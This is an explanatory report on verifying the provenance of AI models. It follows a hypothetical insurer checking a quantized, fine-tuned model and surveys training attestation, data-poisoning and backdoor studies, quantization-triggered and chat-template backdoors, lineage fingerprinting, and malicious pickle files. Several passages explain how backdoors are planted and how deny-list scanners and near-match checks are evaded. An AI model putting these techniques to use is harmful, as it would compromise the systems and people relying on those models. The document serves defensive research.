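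For Tessel's fine-tuning run, Atlas would hash Heron-8B and the letters, check the TEE before training started, and track changes to the weights and settings during the run. It would then sign a record with a key generated inside the TEE. That record would include the hash of the previous record for each input, such as Alder Labs' record of training Heron-8B. A verifier can follow these hashes back through the stages and notice if a stage is missing or out of order.

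All the records go into a transparency log, along with the expected hashes of models, datasets and software. The operator can only add entries to this log. Before a stage begins, Atlas checks the signatures on its inputs, compares their hashes with the expected values, and traces their history as far back as the buyer's policy requires.

The prototype recorded the fine-tuning of two small models, a BERT language model and a model that ranks search results. It added less than 8 percent to training time in tests that Spoczynski and colleagues call preliminary. They protected the transfer of data between the main processor and the GPU, but support for attesting what happens on the GPU itself was still immature. They left training across several machines to future work. Developers train models the size of Heron-8B on many GPUs at once, so the prototype could not have covered most of that computation.

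### Attacks on trusted hardware

Atlas's threat model excludes physical attacks. It also excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. This is a problem because the company that owns the computers is one of the suspected attackers, and its staff can open the cases.

In 2025 several academic groups used physical access to attack TEEs from Intel and AMD. They placed inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory to observe or manipulate the encrypted traffic. In the most serious cases they recovered the keys used to sign statements about what the hardware is running. An attacker with such a key can sign a valid statement about a program that never ran in a TEE. In January 2026, researchers described a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious host interfere with a protected virtual machine using software alone.

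Manufacturers can often fix flaws of the second kind with an update, but they generally treat physical attacks as out of scope for these products. A hardware-signed record is therefore good protection against falsification by a dishonest developer who rents the machine or an intruder who breaks in remotely. It is weaker protection against falsification by the data centre's owner, so Marlow should ask who had physical access.

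### Re-running parts of the training

Another approach is to repeat some of the training instead of observing it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), originally as a way for developers to prove that they had done the training themselves. The developer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between them and in what order. A verifier then picks some of these intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

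Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud adapted the method to claims about data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, and their verifier also checks for this effect. If a checkpoint does not show it for the data that supposedly came just before, the trainer's account is suspect.

Repeating the same steps usually doesn't give exactly the same weights, which complicates the comparison. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that may vary between runs or between chip models, and the small rounding differences grow over many training steps.

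The verifier therefore has to accept checkpoints that are close but not identical, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original proposal, forged proofs with a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. They argued that nobody could design a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reduced the rounding problem in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). Their trainer computes at higher precision than it needs and records how it rounded borderline results, so that a verifier with a different GPU can reproduce the weights exactly. This removes the need for a tolerance but requires extra computation and storage.

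Sampling can also miss undeclared data. If Tessel's run has 1,000 segments, one of which involved undeclared data, a verifier who repeats 20 at random has a 2 percent chance of picking that one. Repeating all of them takes as much computation as the original training. The verifier also needs the data, and Tessel may have no right to share its customers' letters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish that a computation followed the rules without revealing its inputs. Such a proof could show which batches of an approved dataset the trainer used, but somebody still has to decide whether to approve the dataset.

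### A true record of poisoned data

Even flawless hardware and a complete set of checkpoints would not expose the doctored letters if they were already in Tessel's dataset. The platform would hash the dataset with the letters in it, so the record would be accurate, and a verifier who repeated the entire run would get a model with the same backdoor.

Records can expose this attack if an employee added the letters after Tessel had cleaned and hashed the data, because the hash of the training input would not match the hash of the cleaned dataset. But if the letters came from an outside supplier before anyone made the first record, the hashes would match and would not reveal the attack.

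An attacker may not need many poisoned documents. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published what were then the largest experiments on this question, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

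Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

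They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to Tessel's case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model about as large as Heron-8B, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Tessel therefore could not count on many thousands of good letters to offset a few hundred bad ones.

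However, the figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Gibberish is easy to plant and measure, while approving one garage's claims is a subtler behaviour. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The study did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

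Two studies from 2026 got different results on whether the effects of poisoned training data survive later training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added posts to public discussions in the training data so that models would favour one of two named entities. Instruction tuning, a later stage that teaches a model to answer requests, removed more of the effect in larger models. About 40 percent remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15 percent in one with 1.3 billion.

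Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a trigger for a harmful action in models that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor survived three later stages of clean training and was stronger in larger models, across sizes from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Most of these experiments poisoned 0.1 percent of the data, far more than Souly and colleagues did. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor was weak but present. The model took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 percent of test prompts. This result comes from a single training run.

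The two studies' results probably differ because of what the attackers planted. Instruction tuning on ordinary conversations can shift a model's general preferences, but those conversations rarely include the trigger, so the tuning does little to remove a response to it. If that is right, a backdoor like the garage's is more durable than a change to general preferences. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the origin of pretraining data as part of a model's security.

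### Tracing a poisoned source

Training records are most useful after someone has found poisoned data. Suppose an auditor traces the doctored letters to a file that Tessel bought from a data broker. Every developer who kept training records can search them for the file's hash. Tessel might find that it also trained a second model on the file, and the broker's other customers could check their own models. Maruseac (2025) described such a search in a conference talk, using the open-source tool GUAC to analyse signatures, model cards, SLSA records and inventories together.

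The search works only if every change to a dataset has its own record, with the hashes of the input and output. Removing even one duplicate letter changes a dataset's hash, and, according to *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, datasets often change through cleaning, copying and extension without getting a new version number. When a developer merges several datasets, the record has to list them all, because they can't be identified from the merged file's hash.

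Some data has no stable version to hash. A dataset may be a list of web addresses, and the list's hash stays the same when the pages change. Databases that grow continuously, such as search logs, have a similar problem. To address this, Google is exploring building the training record from its existing logs of data access. Those logs show which data a job read, so they could reveal inputs that the developer forgot or chose not to declare.

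Signed records may come too late for older datasets, because nobody can trace a bad document through a collection whose compilers never recorded its sources. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites the Data Provenance Initiative, a project that documented missing or ambiguous licence and attribution information across widely used collections.

A search that finds nothing also doesn't clear a model, because the model's dependency list may be incomplete. Marlow would face a gap in the records even if Tessel's were perfect, because Tessel's would end at its own file and qmill published no record of the conversion that produced the copy on Marlow's server.

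## Checking that a converted or fine-tuned model comes from its stated original

Marlow has only qmill's statement that the four-bit file on its server came from Tessel's Heron-Claims. This is a derivation claim, meaning a claim that one model was made from another by a stated step, such as quantization or fine-tuning. It needs its own evidence because whoever carries out the step can also alter the model in other ways.

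Tessel's signature on W doesn't match Q, and Marlow can't use it to work out what hash an honest conversion should have. qmill could sign Q as well, but Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that a cheating quantizer can also validly sign a backdoored file. To check that Q came from W, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the result with Q.

Programmers already do this with ordinary software. A build is reproducible if independent people who compile the same source code get the same bytes, which lets anyone check a published program against its source. More than 96 percent of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux operating system, pass this test. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai reported how far quantized models are from meeting this standard.

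### What a rebuilder needs to know

Liu and Tsai write the conversion as Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E), where T is the quantization program and the other symbols are its inputs:

| Symbol | Input | In qmill's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| W | Full-precision weights | Tessel's Heron-Claims, at 16 bits per weight |
| θ | Recipe: the number format for each part of the model | About four bits for most parts, more for some |
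| C | Calibration data: a file that estimates how much each weight matters, made by running the model on sample text | A file that qmill made, or none |
| M | Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | Copied from Tessel |
| E | Build environment: program version, compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings | qmill's computer |

They studied GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models on ordinary computers. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and dropped two that had no model weights. They checked the other 198 and found none for which the publisher had disclosed enough for a third party to rebuild a representative file.

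For 148 of the 198, the full-precision weights and any calibration file were available, and only the record of the program version and environment was missing. That count is generous because it includes fine-tuned models for which only the parent's weights were available. Nineteen model pages listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter.

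No file could have passed on its metadata alone, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. The audit shows that publishers don't record enough, but it doesn't show whether someone could rebuild the files anyway.

### Rebuilding eight published files

Liu and Tsai tested this on four Qwen models quantized by bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository included the full-precision weights, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release. Each also had a four-bit and an eight-bit version of the model, so there were eight files to rebuild.

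They could rebuild one of the eight files using only the disclosed inputs and the standard recipe. They then supplied two details that the model pages omitted: the exact recipe and a compiler setting for arithmetic. The common four-bit label, Q4_K_M, does not specify the format of every part of a model, and bartowski had kept some parts at higher precision. With both details, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, and five matched on ARM processors. The comparison covered the weights but not the metadata, where the program records local file paths.

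Two of the three mismatches on ARM were harmless because the differing bytes represented the same numbers. The file that failed on both processors came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapted its code to the computer that compiled it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, but none matched more than about half of that file's tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up a model.

Marlow could read the recipe from the header of qmill's file, but it would need to get the calibration file from qmill. When Liu and Tsai recreated a calibration file from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original's. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005 percent, but the differences changed 141 of the quantized model's 335 tensors.

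This was a small trial with one unusually open publisher. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone willing to guess the environment could rebuild at least three of the 198 audited files, but nobody has measured the full number. If Tessel publishes its full-precision weights, Marlow can more simply check Tessel's signature and quantize the weights itself, without ever loading qmill's file.

### How an arithmetic setting changes the weights

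The quantization program divides the weights into small blocks. It stores a scale for each block and a small whole number for each weight, so that multiplying the two gives roughly the original weight. The program searches for the scale that produces the smallest error.

That search involves many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some processors can do this in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the product, 1.0201, is rounded to 1.02 before the subtraction, and 0.0001 if only the final result is rounded. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference this small can decide which one the program picks, and the choice affects the whole block.

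With default settings, Liu and Tsai got different files from x86 and ARM computers for three of the four formats they tested. When they switched off the combined operation, the files matched in all four formats. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.744 with the operation on and 10.750 with it off, a difference of 0.06 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They measured perplexity on only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in one four-bit format. In July 2026 a developer proposed switching the operation off by default in llama.cpp, but the project had not adopted the change by September.

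### Why a near match is not enough

Without a fixed setting, Marlow might accept a file that almost matches its own rebuild. In Liu and Tsai's four-bit test model, untampered builds on different computers disagreed on 0.22 percent of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Random tampering changed each affected weight by about 20 times as much, so a statistical test could usually detect it. But a test that accepted all the differences they had seen between untampered builds detected tampering reliably only when it affected at least about 0.2 percent of the weights. An attacker could hide roughly two million random edits below that level.

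A targeted attack needs to change far fewer weights. Liu and Tsai edited only the weights that represent a single token (a word or piece of a word), and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of three prompts, and every edit was too small for any of their statistics to detect. An exact hash comparison would have revealed them all.

Rebuilding only a random sample of blocks has a similar weakness. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks, the probability that k random checks miss all the altered ones is about (1 − m/N)^k. For example, if the attacker has altered 1,000 of a million blocks, 3,000 checks miss the tampering with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent.

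If the attacker altered only ten blocks, however, the same 3,000 checks would miss all of them 97 percent of the time. Marlow would need about 260,000 checks to reduce that to 5 percent, or 950,000 if the attacker altered only one block.

Liu and Tsai therefore prefer a full rebuild. They propose that the converter sign a list of all inputs, including the environment and the hash of the calibration file. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a transparency log, where a company like Marlow could look them up. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a cheating converter, as long as the listed inputs can produce only one file.

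### Honest conversions of malicious weights

A successful rebuild proves only that the conversion was honest. If Tessel's weights already contain the garage backdoor, qmill's faithful copy will still pass.

Testing Tessel's original might not reveal the problem either. An attacker can prepare weights that seem harmless at full precision but become harmful when quantized, as *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed for GGUF. The person who quantizes such a model may be innocent, and a rebuilder would reproduce the harmful file exactly.

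The best available check is to compare a model's behaviour before and after quantization. *AGENTQ* (2026) recommends running the same model at full precision and under each quantization setting, and flagging any divergence. The contractor's adapter needs the same check, because an adapter can also be harmless with a full-precision base model and harmful with a quantized one. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) proposes testing the adapter with both the full-precision base and the quantized base chosen for deployment. Marlow would run past claims with known correct decisions through both combinations and look for new errors. Inspecting the adapter's weights would be less useful, because in the *Hijacking* study a malicious adapter's weight statistics stayed close to those of a harmless one.

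Ordinary quantization changes some answers too, so Marlow has to decide how much difference to tolerate. It also needs test claims that activate the backdoor, which is why *AGENTQ* describes the comparison as strongest when a tester combines it with a search for triggers.

### Testing for shared ancestry in the weights

Rebuilding a fine-tuned model is rarely practical, because Marlow would have to repeat Tessel's training. A lineage test supports the weaker claim that two models are more alike than independently trained models would be. Such tests rely on a fingerprint, a set of measurements taken from a model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) requires a fingerprint to be robust, meaning that a model's descendants still resemble it after modification, and unique, meaning that unrelated models do not resemble it even if they share its architecture.

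*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a model's hidden units, the small processing elements inside each layer. This order is arbitrary because shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. Two independent training runs therefore put similar units in unrelated positions, whereas fine-tuning adjusts units without moving them. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and measures how well their positions agree. If the models are independent, the pairing amounts to a random shuffle, so the test can give the exact probability of such close agreement by chance.

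Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, each with an extremely small probability of chance agreement. One of the models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after it split from its parent, more than a third as many as the parent was trained on. The test found no relationship between two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starting points.

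Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test. It pairs units between the two models twice, using two sets of internal values that a shuffle should rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. This test still identified related models after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but it does not give exact probabilities.

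Both tests need a suspected relative. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a tool that searches for one in a database of 37 base models. They intended it as an alternative to Hugging Face's field for a model's parent, which is optional and unverified. More than 60 percent of models on the site document no parent. For a model with seven billion parameters, the tool reads samples of 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes.

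The tool named the correct parent for all 13 models in the scored test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the comparisons were independent, zero errors in 107 would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 3 percent.

Bin Adil and Aamir also tried the tool on a four-bit GGUF copy of Mistral-7B, the same kind of file as qmill's. Its weights had a similarity of 0.998 to the original's and 0.003 to those of an unrelated model. Marlow could probably use the tool to confirm that qmill's file belongs to the Heron family. But at four bits, rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the tool cannot tell a plain quantized copy from one that somebody fine-tuned first. qmill could have added a backdoor by fine-tuning the model before quantizing it.

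### A false accusation in South Korea

On 1 January 2026, the head of the Korean startup Sionic AI publicly alleged that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. The allegation mattered because the government had selected Solar for a project to build independent Korean models. The next day, according to Digital Today, Upstage's chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government and called for an apology.

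The accusation relied on the models' LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that adjust the strength of signals between layers. The cosine similarity between the models' weights, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was as high as 0.99 out of 1.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* withdrew that conclusion. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close in value, so their cosine similarity is high for almost any two models. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a similarity of about 0.99 even though one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first removes this effect and gives the Pearson correlation, which is −1 here.

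The correlation was about 0.01 for Solar and GLM. Sionic AI measured it at about 1.0 for GLM and a known fine-tune of GLM, and at 0.02 for GLM and an independent Microsoft model. The Microsoft model also had a raw similarity of 0.99 to both Solar and GLM, so a comparison with even one unrelated model would have prevented the accusation. Sionic AI adds that LayerNorm weights are too small a part of a model to prove or rule out that it derives from another.

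In July 2025, there was a dispute over whether Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), by an anonymous group, compared how widely the weights vary in each layer of the two models. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, against a baseline of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. The group acknowledged that its method is less reliable for small models, whose weights may resemble each other by coincidence.

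### Comparing what two models write

If the weights are not available, a tester can compare outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. They then compare the model under test in the same way with control models, which have similar abilities but are not its ancestors.

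Suppose Heron-Claims agrees with Heron-8B on 1,800 of 3,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 1,050. The test identifies Heron-8B as the parent only if its lead over every control is too large to attribute to chance. A correction for multiple comparisons keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5 percent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models with up to four billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true parent–child pairs, and 90 to 95 percent of the pairs it reported were correct. On the benchmark of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of true pairs found from 56 to 77 percent, but the share of reported pairs that were correct fell from 95 to 92 percent. Models trained on similar data resemble each other, and a more sensitive test also picks up that resemblance.

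The choice of controls matters even more. With four randomly chosen controls, only 55 percent of the reported pairs were correct on one benchmark, and fewer than 10 percent on the other, which included specialised models. To test Heron-Claims fairly, Marlow should include other models trained on insurance text among the controls, because any insurance model would look like a relative if the controls were all general models.

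Weights are usually better evidence than outputs when a tester can get them. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared seven methods on language models with about 30 million parameters. Three methods that compare weights separated descendants from independent models without error, while a method based on the models' outputs made some mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two independently trained models did. They used a raw measure of difference without controls, so this doesn't contradict Nikolić and colleagues' results, but it shows how far fine-tuning can change a model's outputs.

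Other fingerprints use more specific traits. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal activity associated with refusing a request. In tests on 76 derived models, this fingerprint was robust to quantization, fine-tuning, adapters and merging, but vulnerable to changes that break a model's safety training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the original model's training examples. Later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, so a descendant's behaviour correlates with that order. Alder Labs could run this test on a suspected copy of Heron-8B, but Marlow could do so only if Alder Labs shared its training order.

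People can deliberately hide a model's origin. Nikolić and colleagues left such evasion out of their study, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeat fingerprints previously considered robust. Weight-based tests also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's outputs without reusing its weights. Failing to find a parent is therefore weak evidence that a model is original.

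The more serious problem for Marlow is that a correct match doesn't rule out tampering. If qmill added a backdoor to Heron-Claims before quantizing it, the result is still a descendant of Heron-Claims and should pass a lineage test. These tests are more useful after somebody has reported a flaw in a base model such as Heron-8B, because they can find descendants whose inventories list no ancestor.

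## Scanning and isolating model files that can run code

Even a file that does descend from Heron-Claims can attack the computer that opens it. Some model formats hold code as well as weights, and that code runs with the permissions of the program that loads the model. On Marlow's server, it could copy passwords or customer records before the model had processed any letters. Marlow therefore also needs evidence that loading the file only loads a model.

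The garage backdoor would not violate this claim, because it is in the weights and acts only through the model's output. It would also survive conversion to another file format. Malicious code can do anything the loading program can do, but Marlow can remove it by extracting the weights and discarding the rest.

### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the main software for building models, has long used it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a small program. Python rebuilds the saved object by following the file's instructions one at a time. Most instructions create simple values such as numbers and lists, but some import a named function from the software on the computer, and others call that function with arguments from the file.

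A harmless file uses these calls to rebuild arrays of weights, but a malicious one can call a function that runs operating system commands. Python makes these calls while loading the file, before the user has a model to inspect.

In March 2025, 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files, according to Kellas and colleagues. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them in only 9.3 percent of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, but it covers only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas the earlier count included older ones. New publishers are probably moving away from pickle while old files stay in use. Some new pickle files are also popular, including one from OpenAI that had 7.2 million downloads a month.

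qmill's file is in GGUF, a format without pickle instructions, but the contractor's adapter might be a pickle file. In 2026, Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, reported a malicious upload to Hugging Face that posed as a LoRA adapter. When loaded, it collected information about the computer and sent it to outside addresses.

### Why deny-lists fail

PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, reads a pickle file's instructions without executing them. It checks each imported function against a deny-list of dangerous functions and warns if it finds a match. Hugging Face also uses outside scanners, including one from the security firm Protect AI.

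An attacker can avoid a deny-list by calling a function that is not on it. Python and its machine-learning libraries contain thousands of functions, and some run commands indirectly. Ali and Case tried 15 versions of an attack, each using a different function. PickleScan caught 11, and ModelScan, another deny-list scanner, caught 7. A scanner must also find the pickle instructions inside whatever archive or compressed file contains them. In ten tests of different packaging, none of the four scanners that read files without running them caught more than five.

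Deny-lists also produce false alarms, because harmless models use some of the functions that attackers use, such as getattr, which fetches part of an object by name. Qin and colleagues examined 21 files from popular repositories that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found all of them harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used getattr to rebuild themselves.

In January 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner, PickleScan, had missed, and named the technique "nullifAI". Both files were damaged, so PickleScan could not process them properly. But Python runs a file's instructions as it reads them, and would have executed the malicious part before reaching the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than an attempt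 to imitate a popular model.

### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file contains the weights and a short header with their names and shapes. It has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so the loader has nothing to execute. A bug in the loader could still cause harm, but independent auditors have examined the format.

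Marlow should ask the contractor for the adapter in this format. If only a pickle version exists, somebody has to load it once to convert it, preferably on a machine with no network connection and no sensitive data. Publishers often leave the old pickle file beside the converted one, so Marlow also has to check that its server loads the converted file.

A model file can run code even if its format avoids pickle. Keras and Skops, two tools for saving and sharing models, store a model's structure as JSON text, and their loaders import the functions named in that text. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six flaws in the two tools, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code.

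One of these flaws was that Keras's "safe mode" had no effect on files in an older format and gave no warning. Google's security team told the researchers that it did not consider safe mode "reliable enough to be a security boundary", but the Keras developers fixed the flaw.

### A list of permitted operations for each library

An allow-list permits only named functions and blocks all others, so an attacker gains nothing by finding an obscure function. PyTorch's built-in weights-only loader, the default since late 2024, uses an allow-list, but its fixed list is too short for many legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15 percent had at least one model the loader would reject.

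Their own system, PickleBall, makes separate lists for each library. It starts from the library's source code for the type of model the user expects, follows the types of all the model's parts, and collects the functions needed to rebuild them. It produces two lists, one of functions and classes a file may import and a much shorter one of those it may call. For the image library YOLOv11, the lists had 1,816 and 61 entries.

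During loading, PickleBall replaces any import not on the list with an inert placeholder. The model still loads unless something uses the placeholder, in which case PickleBall stops with an error.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It blocked all the malicious models and loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8 percent), while PyTorch's loader loaded 157. Of the 51 harmless models PickleBall refused, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, whose files often use inconsistent names for the same function. Making a list of allowed operations took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it added about 2 percent to loading time.

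PickleBall only works if the user knows which library a model belongs to, and Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before the tool could analyse them. An attacker might also combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though the researchers knew of no such attack and left the question open.

### Loading the file in isolation

Marlow could load a file on an isolated machine and watch what it does instead of trying to predict it. A program must send the operating system a request, called a system call, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. These calls can be recorded however well an attacker disguises the code that makes them.

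But loading a benign model can also produce thousands of system calls. In an earlier study that Ali and Case cite, 84 percent of the models flagged in this way were false alarms. Their system, ModelShield, labels each call with the loading or inference step that caused it, including calls made by any programs the model starts. It also runs the model on an artificial input, because some payloads don't run until the model is first used.

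ModelShield then compares the calls with 195 attack patterns. One pattern requires the program to read a credentials file, connect to an outside address and send data there. Reading a sensitive file alone does not trigger an alarm. For some patterns, ModelShield also checks that the amount of data sent roughly matches the amount read. The median test took 12.3 seconds.

Ali and Case ran ModelShield and several other tools on the models that Kellas and colleagues had collected. The figures for PyTorch's loader come from the original PickleBall study:

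| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Deny-list | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Deny-list | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Deny-list and other file checks | 82 | 91 |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | One fixed allow-list | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allow-list for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Isolated run | 47 | 0 |

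The total of 37 misses overstates how poorly ModelShield performed. Twenty-three of the files ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Four were broken, and one had no payload. The other nine needed Windows or missing software, and ModelShield caught five of these once Ali and Case had installed what the files needed.

But a real attacker could exploit the same weakness. Code that waits for a certain date or input may do nothing during a 12-second test, so Marlow should also restrict its live server's network access and permissions to limit the damage from a payload that activates later.

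### How the results vary between tests

A scanner's false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless files the testers choose. PickleScan flagged 6 percent of the harmless models in Ali and Case's test but 29 percent in Qin and colleagues'. The second test included many files that Hugging Face had failed to scan or wrongly labelled unsafe, so it was probably harder than a test on an ordinary sample.

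The results for Fickling, an allow-list scanner, differed even more. In Ali and Case's test, it caught only two of the 84 malicious models, and they say it could not read PyTorch's archives. Qin and colleagues found that it missed only 1.2 percent of the malicious files it managed to scan, although most of their malicious files came from the same collection. Different versions or settings may explain the difference. In both tests, Fickling flagged almost every harmless model, which makes it useless as an automatic filter.

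Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, checks both which functions a file imports and how it uses them. It traces the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then gives the relevant steps to a language model to judge. In their test, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 harmless ones. But with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, it missed 24 malicious files.

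### How many malicious models there are

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These are scanner alerts, and far fewer have been confirmed as attacks.

Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 40,000 models on two other hubs. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones. They described two models from each period as real-world malware.

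One of these gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it. Checking the file size would have been enough to raise suspicion, because the file was 10 kilobytes and the model it was presented as needs about 300 megabytes of weights.

PickleScan caught 23 of the 41 malicious models and ModelAudit caught 38. ModelShield's score on this set is uninformative because ModelShield found the 41 models. Ali and Case therefore ran the four file-reading scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together the scanners flagged 565, of which eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of those eight. A security team that relied on the scanners would have had to examine about 70 flagged models for each malicious one.

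### Payloads in files that load safely

qmill's GGUF file could pass all these tests and still contain a payload in the chat template that formats the model's input. In a GGUF file the template is stored with the weights. It is a short program that can include conditions, and it runs every time someone uses the model.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to chat templates to insert hidden instructions whenever the user's message contained a trigger phrase. Across 18 models, the trigger reduced average factual accuracy from 90 to 15 percent, while answers without it showed no measurable change. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag several altered models that the researchers uploaded and later removed.

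If qmill planted the garage backdoor this way, rebuilding the quantized weights from Tessel's original would not reveal it, because the weights would match exactly. Isolation would not help either, since the template only produces text and makes no suspicious system calls.

Marlow can extract the template and compare it with Tessel's, as Fogel and colleagues recommend, or have its server use Tessel's template instead. The comparison is harder for a hub, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. But the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to review them all and then check new ones as they appear.

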